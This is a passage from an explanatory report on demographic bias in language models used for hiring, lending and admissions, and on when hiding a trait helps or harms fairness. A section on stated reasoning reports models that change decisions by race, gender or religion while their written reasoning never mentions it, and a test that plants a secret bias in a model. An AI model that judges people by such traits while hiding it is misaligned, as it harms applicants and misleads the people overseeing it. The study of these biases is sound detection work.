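In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much these remaining cues matter. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a language model write a neutral, nameless résumé for each. They made 40 variants of each résumé by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each variant suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, with five variants for each of the eight groups. For example, speaking English, Mandarin and Hokkien suggested a Chinese applicant, while building custom PCs suggested a man and baking pastries a woman. All 41 versions of a résumé had the same qualifications, and none of the jobs required a particular language.

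The researchers first asked 18 language models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls both when a model misses members of a group and when it puts the wrong people in it. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers also measured how the score changed with the number of cues:

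| Cues on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages alone revealed ethnicity but not gender, which became clear only as the weaker cues accumulated. Every row except the first included languages, so the table doesn't show how well the other cues would reveal ethnicity without them. Volunteering at a mosque, one of the Malay cues, would presumably reveal a good deal.

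The models then judged the applicants in two tests. In the first, a model chose between a variant and its neutral original, so an even-handed model would pick each about half the time. The gap in win rates between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. In the second, a model scored all 41 résumés for a job from 1 to 100. The résumés should have tied, but the average group had a top-scoring résumé for only about 30% of the jobs, and the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.3 points. An employer that interviews only the top scorers could reject an applicant over a hobby that changed the score by a point or two.

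Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally did better than Indian and Malay ones, and Chinese men did best. In the scoring test, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. This order was fairly consistent across models, although the gaps were modest.

An employer could argue that some of the cues are relevant to the job, since somebody from a robotics club may be good at solving problems. Tan and colleagues therefore compared résumés that differed only in the languages listed, and all four models chose the Chinese version most often. However, about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a model might reasonably treat Mandarin as useful with customers even where the advertisement doesn't mention it. The cues were also deliberate stereotypes that human volunteers recognised almost perfectly, so subtler cues on real résumés might have less effect.

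### American tests of names and colleges

In most tests of interview decisions in the United States, newer models favour the groups that human employers have tended to reject. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés under names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompt contained little besides the résumé and the warning, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less.

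The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. For the model Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The language about diversity in the description of Meta's culture did not seem to explain the gaps, which stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted it.

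The researchers also tested anonymised résumés, adding membership of a college's alumni technology network to each. They paired two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with two mostly white ones, Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities and of broadly similar academic standing. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another on highly selective hiring. A college signals more than race, though, so this result alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race.

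Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found smaller gaps. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. They then had fourteen models decide, yes or no, whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. The researchers based their design on a field experiment with large American employers, which had found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white-sounding names.

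None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white-sounding names. Four showed no significant racial gap, and nine favoured Black-sounding names by at most 3.0 points. Most of the later models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap.

Names can change individual decisions even when the average gap is zero, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the name changed the answer in 3,643 pairs (15%). About 2,180 changes favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the white-sounding one, leaving a gap of only 3 points. Even the steadiest of the later models gave different answers in 547 pairs. Some of these changes may be due to the particular names rather than to race, but a candidate who loses an interview because of a name has a complaint in either case.

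Comparing two names also can't show the effect of removing names altogether. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and reports that some models scored the named versions lower while others scored them higher. An employer whose software anonymised only some applications could therefore create a new difference between applicants.

### The same résumé at a different salary

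Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked models to estimate salaries instead of choosing whom to interview, and the models gave men higher estimates. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and a few descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

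Five models read each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations, the men's versions got higher salary estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences by race were less consistent. In the ordinary recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant with GPT-3.5 and none with Llama.

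Whether removing names would close the gender gap depends on which cues caused it. To find out, the researchers swapped the descriptions in 300 of the résumés, so that some men were "empathetic" and some women "decisive". They tested four models in both roles, for eight cases in total. The masculine descriptions raised the salary in all eight, by $824 to $2,245. A man's name, title and pronouns significantly raised it in only four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

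Deleting names would therefore leave a large part of this gap if men and women describe themselves differently. But an employer might have reasons to pay a "technical lead" more than a "people manager", two of the phrases in the study, so the part of the gap that comes from self-descriptions is harder to call unfair than the part that comes from "Mr".

### Dialect

Dialect can reveal a speaker's background without naming it. Résumés mostly follow standard written English, but cover letters, messages and interview transcripts may not. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed models texts in African American Language and in standard American English, then asked about the person who had written each text without mentioning race. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, matched speakers of African American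 Language with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases, the models chose the death penalty more often for defendants whose statements were in that dialect.

When the researchers asked the same models directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave entirely positive descriptions, but they described dialect speakers entirely negatively. The researchers found that training on human feedback had widened this difference, because it improved what the models said about the group without changing how they judged the dialect.

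Newer models still show this split. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 rated people with Black-sounding names as hireable more often than people with white-sounding names, by 3 points on average, when short biographies differed only in the name. But when short introductions differed only in dialect, all 19 rated the writer in African American Language as hireable less often, by 30 points on average.

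The gap was even larger, at 77 points, when the models judged whether a text sounded professional. Some gap is unsurprising there, because sounding professional partly means following the conventions of business English. Sixteen models also rated dialect speakers as less intelligent, which is harder to justify because the texts had the same content.

Törnberg's results on names also depended on the question. The models that rated people with Black-sounding names more hireable mostly rated them less self-disciplined too, in 18 cases out of 19 and by 6 points on average. An employer that asked a model "would you hire this person?" might see a small advantage for Black candidates, while one that hired on the model's self-discipline scores would see a disadvantage. This could happen even if the employer gave the model no information about race or temperament beyond a name and a biography.

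Comparing candidates directly may increase dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in dialect. The models rated the dialect versions more negatively on many of the traits, and the differences grew when a model rated both versions together. Naming the dialects in the prompt increased them further. Training a model to give both versions the same rating narrowed the gaps on some traits when it rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

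Unlike these models, the reward models in the previous section did not consistently favor one dialect over another. But they scored answers to a question, while these models judged the person who wrote the text.

### Why the results conflict

The table sets the main results side by side. Gaps are in percentage points except for the salaries.

| Test | What differed | Decision | Who did better | Size of the gap |
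|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Languages and pastimes | Choice against a neutral résumé | Chinese and Caucasian applicants | 6.5 on average between best and worst groups |
| Karvonen and Marks | Names, with realistic context | Interview | Black and female applicants | Up to 12 |
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 model | Names | Phone interview | White and male applicants | 2.1 and 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Names | Phone interview | Nobody, or Black and female applicants | Up to 3.0 by race and 5.8 by gender |
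| Keita and colleagues | Names, pronouns and descriptions | Salary | Men | 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Törnberg | Names | "Hireable" or not | People with Black-sounding names | 3 on average |
| Törnberg | Dialect | "Hireable" or not | Writers of standard English | 30 on average |

Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different decisions. A model can recommend more women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them, as some human employers might.

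The bias also varies with the model's age. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained the old bias out of their models, overcorrected, and then moved closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account. They gave white-sounding names a 2.1-point advantage in 2023 and Black-sounding names a 0.6-point advantage in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. Törnberg adds that developers may have corrected the bias that outsiders can test most easily, which is different treatment of two names on the same résumé. That would explain why the same models favour Black-sounding names but penalise the dialect.

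This explanation is plausible, but neither study examined how the developers trained the models. It also fits the college test imperfectly, because the models favoured Howard University graduates even though résumé audits don't usually swap that name. If developers did cause the change, it affected some cues besides names but not dialect.

Changing the prompt can change the same model's results, as the careers-page text did. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tests models in a Japanese setting, notes that many studies have found higher scores for women. But it also cites research in which ChatGPT reproduced the masculine framing of job descriptions in male-dominated fields, and suggests that whether a model favors women or men may depend on such wording.

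Results from one country may not carry over to another either. Caucasian applicants did well in the Singapore test, while white applicants did slightly worse than Black ones in most of the American tests of newer models. The results don't contradict each other, because the Singapore test used different groups and cues, but they do mean that an employer in Singapore would learn little from an American audit of names.

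### Telling the model to ignore a trait

The easiest remedy for an employer is to write "do not discriminate" in the prompt. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, such warnings worked in simple prompts but failed in realistic ones.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used a stricter standard. For each of 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, they wrote versions that stated the person's race and gender and one that stated neither. The version that stated neither shows what the model would decide if it didn't know the person's race and gender, so the researchers could measure how close each instruction brought the model to that decision.

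They measured the distance in log-odds. A distance of 1 means the odds of a yes are those of the blind answer multiplied or divided by about 2.7.

| Instruction | Average distance, Qwen2.5-7B | Average distance, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their blind answers, and of the three, asking them to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. Yet the instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups. Suppose a model gives an application 0 when blind, 2 when the applicant is a woman and 1 when he is a man. If a warning makes it give 4 to both, the gap is gone but both scores are further from the blind answer. Adding the same amount to everybody's score doesn't change who gets a job when applicants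 compete for it, but it can change who is approved when each application has to pass a fixed threshold, as with a loan.

The warning reversed the bias in some decisions. GPT-4.1 favoured men in a scholarship decision by 0.67 on the same scale, but favoured women by 1.95 when the researchers told it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

When the models were shown the answer of a separate copy that had received only the redacted text, they mostly adopted it, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. When it was up to the models to consult a copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B usually left "he" or "she" in the text it sent the copy.

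An employer that can redact a résumé reliably could send the redacted version in the first place. Either way, the remaining text can still reveal the applicant's traits. A résumé that no longer gives the applicant's ethnicity as Malay can still say that the applicant speaks Malay, so this remedy meets the input standard but may still fail the other two.

### Reading the stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which an employer could read to look for bias or request to try to prevent it. In Singapore, when models were asked for a two- or three-sentence explanation, the average gap between groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in one test and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the other. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall pattern wasn't statistically significant. This is good evidence that asking for explanations doesn't reliably reduce bias,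 but only weak evidence that it increases bias.

Karvonen and Marks also got mixed results. When the prompt included details about Meta, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models reasoned first, then returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether reasoning reduces bias, and *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) attributes the conflict to the studies measuring different kinds of fairness on different tasks.

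Reading a model's reasoning is also an unreliable way to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's reasoning didn't mention race or gender as a factor in any of them.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for such unmentioned biases. It works in four steps:

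1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests things that might sway a decision, such as religion or a formal tone.
2. For each suggestion, a model rewrites many applications in two versions, one with more of it and one with less.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and a statistical test checks whether the changed decisions lean in one direction.
4. Another model reads the reasoning behind the changed decisions. If no more than 30% of them cite the suggestion as a reason, it counts as an unmentioned bias.

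The researchers ran the search on seven models making decisions about job interviews, loans and university places. The biases they found shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The gender biases all favoured women, and the racial and ethnic biases all favoured minorities. In one example, one sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision. The model's reasoning never mentioned religion, but treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

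The search also found biases that no one had specified in advance. Two Gemma models had loan approval rates 3 and 4 points higher when the application sounded formal, and three models favored applicants who seemed proficient in English. A lender that checked only for race and gender bias would have missed both, even though favoring fluent English could easily disadvantage immigrants.

The researchers tested the method by instructing a model to secretly favour something, and the search caught 85% of these planted biases. It can miss any bias that the first step doesn't suggest. It may also raise false alarms, because rewriting an application can change more than intended.

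A model can mention race without using it to decide. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up applicants' likely backgrounds far more often than the other models. In university admissions, it sometimes gave diversity as a reason to accept somebody, while in lending it called the applicant's background irrelevant. Someone would have to compare its decisions on matched applications to know whether either statement was true.

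### Suppressing a trait inside the model

If neither instructions nor explanations are reliable, a developer can try to alter the model's internal calculations. Tests of the model's answers may not reveal all the demographic associations that could be altered. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that these associations were broader inside models than in their answers.

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, or vector. Differences in a trait such as race often correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors. Karvonen and Marks used this to suppress race and gender in four open models, whose internal numbers anyone can edit. For race, the method works like this at each layer:

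1. Run many texts about Black people and many about white people through the model, and average the vectors for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the whole to length 1. This gives the race direction, *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a new résumé, move every vector *v* to the midpoint along that direction and leave the rest of it alone:

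*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* is the vector's position along the race direction. If the two groups' averages are at 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, and the edit moves vectors at 2.5 and 5.5 to that point. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits in every layer while the model processed the input and generated its answer.

The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. The edit also narrowed the gap between graduates of Black and white colleges, even though the researchers had found the race direction from unrelated texts, none of them about these colleges. This is the best evidence that the models had been responding to race in that test, not only to the colleges' prestige or location.

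The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by only 0.1 to 3.7 points. A simpler approach, setting the position along the direction to zero, had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

These results are much better than those for instructions, but they measure only gaps in decisions, so they don't show whether all the information about race has been removed. The chest X-ray experiments showed that a small neural network can sometimes recover a trait after linear erasure. An employer that can use a commercial model only through its developer's website or interface can't make this edit itself.

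Developers must pay attention to a trait to suppress it this way, because they start with texts sorted by race or gender. Karvonen and Marks built directions only for race (Black and white) and gender (male and female), so their edit might not affect a preference for formal wording, fluent English or one of Singapore's languages.

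## When has leaving a trait out made decisions fairer, and when has it made them worse?

To hide a trait from a commercial language model, an employer can do little more than edit the résumé. With an ordinary scoring program, leaving a trait out means deleting a column of data, so researchers can build the program with and without that column and compare the decisions. In other studies, researchers hid traits from human judges and employers. Leaving the trait out helped in some of these cases and did harm in others, sometimes to the people it was supposed to protect.

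### Equally accurate programs

Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* that leaving a trait out often hardly changes accuracy. They are answering the usual argument for keeping a trait, which is that more information makes predictions more accurate for everybody. Programs trained on the same records can make about the same number of mistakes and still give different predictions for many people, which researchers call *model multiplicity*.

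Two programs can be almost equally accurate and still treat a group very differently if they disagree on close calls. Suppose 100 jobseekers each have a 52% chance of finding work. A program that predicts "yes" for all of them will be right about 52 times, and one that predicts "no" will be right about 48 times. In a test on 10,000 jobseekers, four extra mistakes would barely change the overall accuracy. But if most of the 100 belong to one group, the choice of program matters a great deal to that group.

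Logistic regression, one of the most common ways to predict a yes or a no, can decide many borderline cases against a group if the trait is one of its inputs. It adds up points for each feature, including a fixed number for the trait, and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest in the middle, so the points that raise one person from 90% to 95% would raise another from 50% to 68%. A fixed penalty for the trait can therefore fit the group's average record and still push many of its members below a 50% threshold.

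Höltgen and Oliver show this with census data from New York. They trained a program to predict from education and sex whether somebody earns at least $50,000. It said yes to men with an associate's degree, usually a two-year qualification, but only to women with a master's. Without sex as an input, it asked everybody for a bachelor's degree. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%. The share of men it classed as high earners fell from 48% to 39%, and the share of women rose from 21% to 45%. (Women came out ahead because more of them had degrees.)

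The main experiments used many more features. The data were about 1.7 million American records on income, 3.2 million on employment and 69,372 on unemployed people in Switzerland. The researchers removed sex or race from the American data, and gender or citizenship from the Swiss data. They tried logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method. Accuracy never fell by as much as 1%, and sometimes it rose. The gap between groups in the share of favourable predictions shrank by 15% to 80%, and by about 20% for race.

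This is good evidence that using a trait can widen gaps between groups without making predictions noticeably better. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because the researchers measured how many people in each group got a yes but not which people deserved one. They also didn't compare leaving the trait out with other remedies, and they warn against assuming that leaving it out is enough.

Höltgen and Oliver's most practical example is job training. Austria's employment service planned to sort unemployed people by their risk of staying unemployed and to offer expensive training only to those at medium risk. The published version of its program took points off for being a woman, and more for women with caring duties, but did not count men's caring duties. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the high-risk group, which would get no training. Defenders said the program reflected people's real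 chances in the labour market. After a long controversy, the service had still not started using it when Höltgen and Oliver wrote.

They had no access to the Austrian data, so they imitated the system with the Swiss records.

| Method | Gender an input? | Men refused training | Women refused training | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression | No | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
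| Boosted trees | Yes | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees | No | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, leaving gender out cut the gap from 4.4 percentage points to 1.6 and lowered AUC, which measures how well the program ranks people, by only 0.003. An agency that kept gender would have to justify refusing training to an extra 2% of women for that small improvement in ranking.

### Race and kidney function

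American medicine has tried leaving race out on a national scale. Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly the millilitres of blood that the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories use equations to estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Studies had found that Black adults have more creatinine on average, and for over two decades the equations raised the estimates for Black patients, by 16% in the 2009 version.

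A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to collect waiting time for a transplant only when the estimate falls below 20. If a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex had the same blood result, and the equation gave 18 for the white patient, it would give 20.9 for the Black patient, so only the white patient could start collecting time. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed Black patients with kidney disease and found that they would have reached the threshold a median of 1.9 years sooner without the adjustment.

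In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, applied the old and new equations to the records of 1.5 million adults in the US military health system. With the new equation, the number of Black adults with moderate or severe kidney disease rose by 58%, from 4,147 to 6,556. The number among all other adults fell by 30%, from 27,596 to 19,213. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* estimated the effect nationally and found smaller changes. The share of Black adults with low kidney function rose from 7.1% to 9.9%, and the share of other adults fell from 7.5% to 5.9%. The two studies used different populations, and only the military study required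 low readings over at least 90 days.

Estimates changed for both groups because researchers refitted the whole equation without race rather than just deleting the adjustment. The result was a compromise between the groups, as in the earlier example of managers' ratings. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), who developed the new equation, compared the estimates with direct measurements. The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimates Black patients' kidney function by 3.6 and overestimates other patients' by 3.9.

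So the typical error for Black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction, while the error for everybody else grew. The case for the new equation therefore depends mostly on which mistakes are worse. Overestimating kidney function delays treatment and transplants, while underestimating it can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis, a lower dose of a drug or being turned down as a kidney donor. For a patient whose kidneys are failing, a delay is probably worse, but some of the 8,383 people who lost their diagnosis in the military study may have needed it.

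Estimating kidney function from cystatin C, a protein in the blood, would avoid much of this trade-off. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of several equations and found that those based on cystatin C were off by an average of only 0.5 units for Black patients and 0.1 for others.

### Giving back waiting time

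Removing race from the equation did not restore waiting time to Black patients who had already lost years of it. The national transplant network barred race-based equations in July 2022 and introduced credits for lost time in January 2023, according to *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (2024) from SRTR, the US registry of transplant patients. Hospitals had to find every Black candidate on their lists and work out when that person would have qualified under a race-free equation.

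HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports on a study of 181,314 kidney transplant candidates. The transplant network credited 21,119 people with a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, and the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. By the end of the study, 7,484 of the people with credits had received a kidney, but white patients still had the highest transplant rate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

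The credits depended on race, although this is often described as a success for removing race from medicine. A hospital that had deleted race from its records couldn't have awarded them. Awarding them also required old laboratory results, which many patients didn't have. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 104 of one hospital's 274 eligible patients lacked the required documents, and only 109 received credits.

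### Musicians behind a screen

The most famous evidence for hiding a trait comes from orchestra auditions, where people make the decisions. From the 1970s, many American orchestras began putting a screen between the musicians and the jury. Some also laid a carpet so that the jury couldn't tell women from men by the sound of their shoes.

In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse studied audition records from eight major orchestras. They concluded that hiding the musician behind a screen raised a woman's chance of getting through some preliminary rounds by 50%, and her chance of winning a final round several times over. These figures became a standard argument for blind hiring.

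In the raw data, however, women did worse on average, relative to men, in auditions with a screen than in auditions without one. Goldin and Rouse suggested that screens had attracted weaker female candidates, so they looked at musicians who had auditioned both ways. This method was sensible, but it left few people to compare. Screens appeared to hurt women in semi-final rounds, and Goldin and Rouse noted that some of their estimates had large standard errors. In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman argued in separate blog posts that the data were too noisy to support the famous figures.

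The study is therefore weak evidence that screens helped women, and it can't be used to estimate how much. Auditions are still close to an ideal case for leaving a trait out, because the jury hears the performance itself and doesn't need to know who is playing to judge it.

### Employers who fill in the gaps

A CV is much harder to interpret than a performance. In 2009 and 2010 the French employment service tested anonymous CVs in eight of the country's about 100 departments. It invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part, and 62% agreed. For each vacancy, the service chose suitable applicants and decided at random whether to remove names, ages, addresses and other personal details from the top of their CVs.

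Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, found that firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the CVs were anonymous. These were people who were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in deprived neighbourhoods. According to The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, their chance of an interview fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 22, while other candidates' rose from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* puts the gap in interview rates at 2.4 percentage points with ordinary CVs and 13 points with anonymous ones. (J-PAL is a network of economists who run randomised trials.)

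The researchers offer two compatible explanations. Firms that volunteered seem to have been unusually keen to hire minority candidates, and anonymous CVs stopped them from doing so. Minority candidates also had more gaps in their work history, and a recruiter who doesn't know that an applicant comes from a poor suburb may blame the applicant, rather than the job market, for a year out of work.

The French government dropped its plan for compulsory anonymous CVs in 2015, partly because of this trial. That may have been a mistake. The trial shows that anonymity can hurt minority candidates at well-meaning firms, but it provides little evidence about the firms most likely to discriminate, because they had little reason to volunteer for it.

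American "ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms, though employers can still check later. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016) cites one estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else.

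Agan and Starr worried that employers who couldn't ask about convictions would guess who had one. An employer that wants to avoid people with convictions may avoid Black applicants instead. This is *statistical discrimination*, which means judging a person by the average of a group because information about the person is missing or hard to get.

They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. The applications went out in pairs, one from a white man and one from a Black man, and the researchers varied at random whether each had a conviction. Employers that had never asked about convictions served as a comparison.

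J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* gives the final figures for companies that had to remove the question about criminal records. Before the law, 10.7% of Black applicants got a callback, 0.8 percentage points below the rate for white applicants. Afterwards, 10.4% of Black applicants got one, and the gap was 4.4 points. White men with convictions gained the most, and Black men without convictions lost.

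These employers were poor at guessing who had a conviction. People who left school and later passed an equivalency test, the GED, are much more likely to have a conviction than people with a high school diploma, and a GED predicts convictions much better than race does. The applications showed whether someone had a GED or a diploma, but this made no difference to who got a call. The employers also seem to have overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race.

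Evidence on actual employment is less clear. Doleac and Hansen (2020) found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by about 3 percentage points. Kaestner and Wang (2024) extended the data to 2019 and found no clear effect. *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (2026) cites estimates that the laws increased employment among people in high-crime neighbourhoods by up to 4%. Patty and Penn's *Ban The Box?* (2022) uses a theoretical model to show that hiding a trait can help both the employer and the applicant, hurt both, or help either at the other's expense. This is partly because hiding the trait changes how much effort applicants put into gaining skills.

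The results of the French trial and of Agan and Starr's don't apply directly to scoring programs, because people made the decisions in both. A recruiter who lacks a fact relies on beliefs about the world, whereas a scoring program can use only patterns in its records. For example, a program trained on accurate conviction records would have given weight to the GED. The results may apply more to language models, which have absorbed many beliefs about groups from their training text.

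### Programs that do worse without the trait

Women commit fewer new crimes than men with similar records. A program that isn't given defendants' sex scores the two groups the same, so its scores will be too high for women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) examined scores in Broward County, Florida, from COMPAS, the program described earlier that predicts reoffending. Among defendants who scored seven, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five.

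A judge who treats everyone who scores seven alike will therefore detain some women who are less dangerous than men the judge releases. If police are more lenient with women, arrest data will overstate the difference in behaviour, but it would take a lot of leniency to explain a gap this large.

After surgery for bowel cancer, doctors decide how closely to monitor a patient by estimating the risk that the cancer will return. For *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023), Khor, Haupt and colleagues built several programs from the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California. The table compares the program that left out race and ethnicity with a simple one that included them, assuming doctors monitor everyone whose predicted risk is at least 5%. "Missed" means the share of patients whose cancer came back despite a predicted risk below 5%.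 "Monitored needlessly" means the share whose cancer did not come back despite a predicted risk of 5% or more.

| Patients | Cancer returned within three years | Missed, race left out | Missed, race included | Monitored needlessly, race left out | Monitored needlessly, race included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
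| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Leaving race out made the program miss more returning cancers in every minority group and fewer among white patients. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply removing race could lead to worse care for minorities.

The researchers' results are more mixed than that. Including race also led to much more needless monitoring of minority patients. The researchers calculated a "net benefit" that weighs missed recurrences against needless monitoring. It was higher with race for Hispanic and Asian patients, and higher without race for white and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everybody had a higher net benefit than using either program. The groups were also small. About 60 of the Asian patients had a recurrence, so the fall from 10.0% to 1.6% is a difference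 of roughly five people.

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make a general argument for including race. They separate making a prediction from deciding what to do with it. They argue that someone who cares about equality should still want the most accurate predictions, and can pursue equality when making the decision, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups. Leaving race out makes the program worse at ranking people within each group, which helps nobody. They tested this on data from a government survey that had followed American students since 1988. If its predictions used race, a college could admit the same number of Black students and get better grades overall, or admit more Black students without lowering overall grades.

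The lender that refused young borrowers could also have benefited from knowing applicants' ages, even without separate thresholds. It would have lent to all 100 younger applicants instead of 20, and its profit would have risen from $31,000 to $35,000.

### Why the same omission helps some people and hurts others

In the lender's case, age changed what another feature meant. A short time in the job was a warning sign for a 45-year-old but meant nothing for a 24-year-old. French recruiters may have read gaps in a CV in a similar way. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* gives a medical example. A family history of bowel cancer is a strong predictor of the disease for white patients but a weaker one for Black patients, possibly because Black patients' records are less complete. A program without race has to treat "no family history" the same way for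 both groups, so it underestimates the risk for some Black patients. This reason for keeping the trait doesn't apply when a feature means the same thing for everybody, as a good performance does in an audition.

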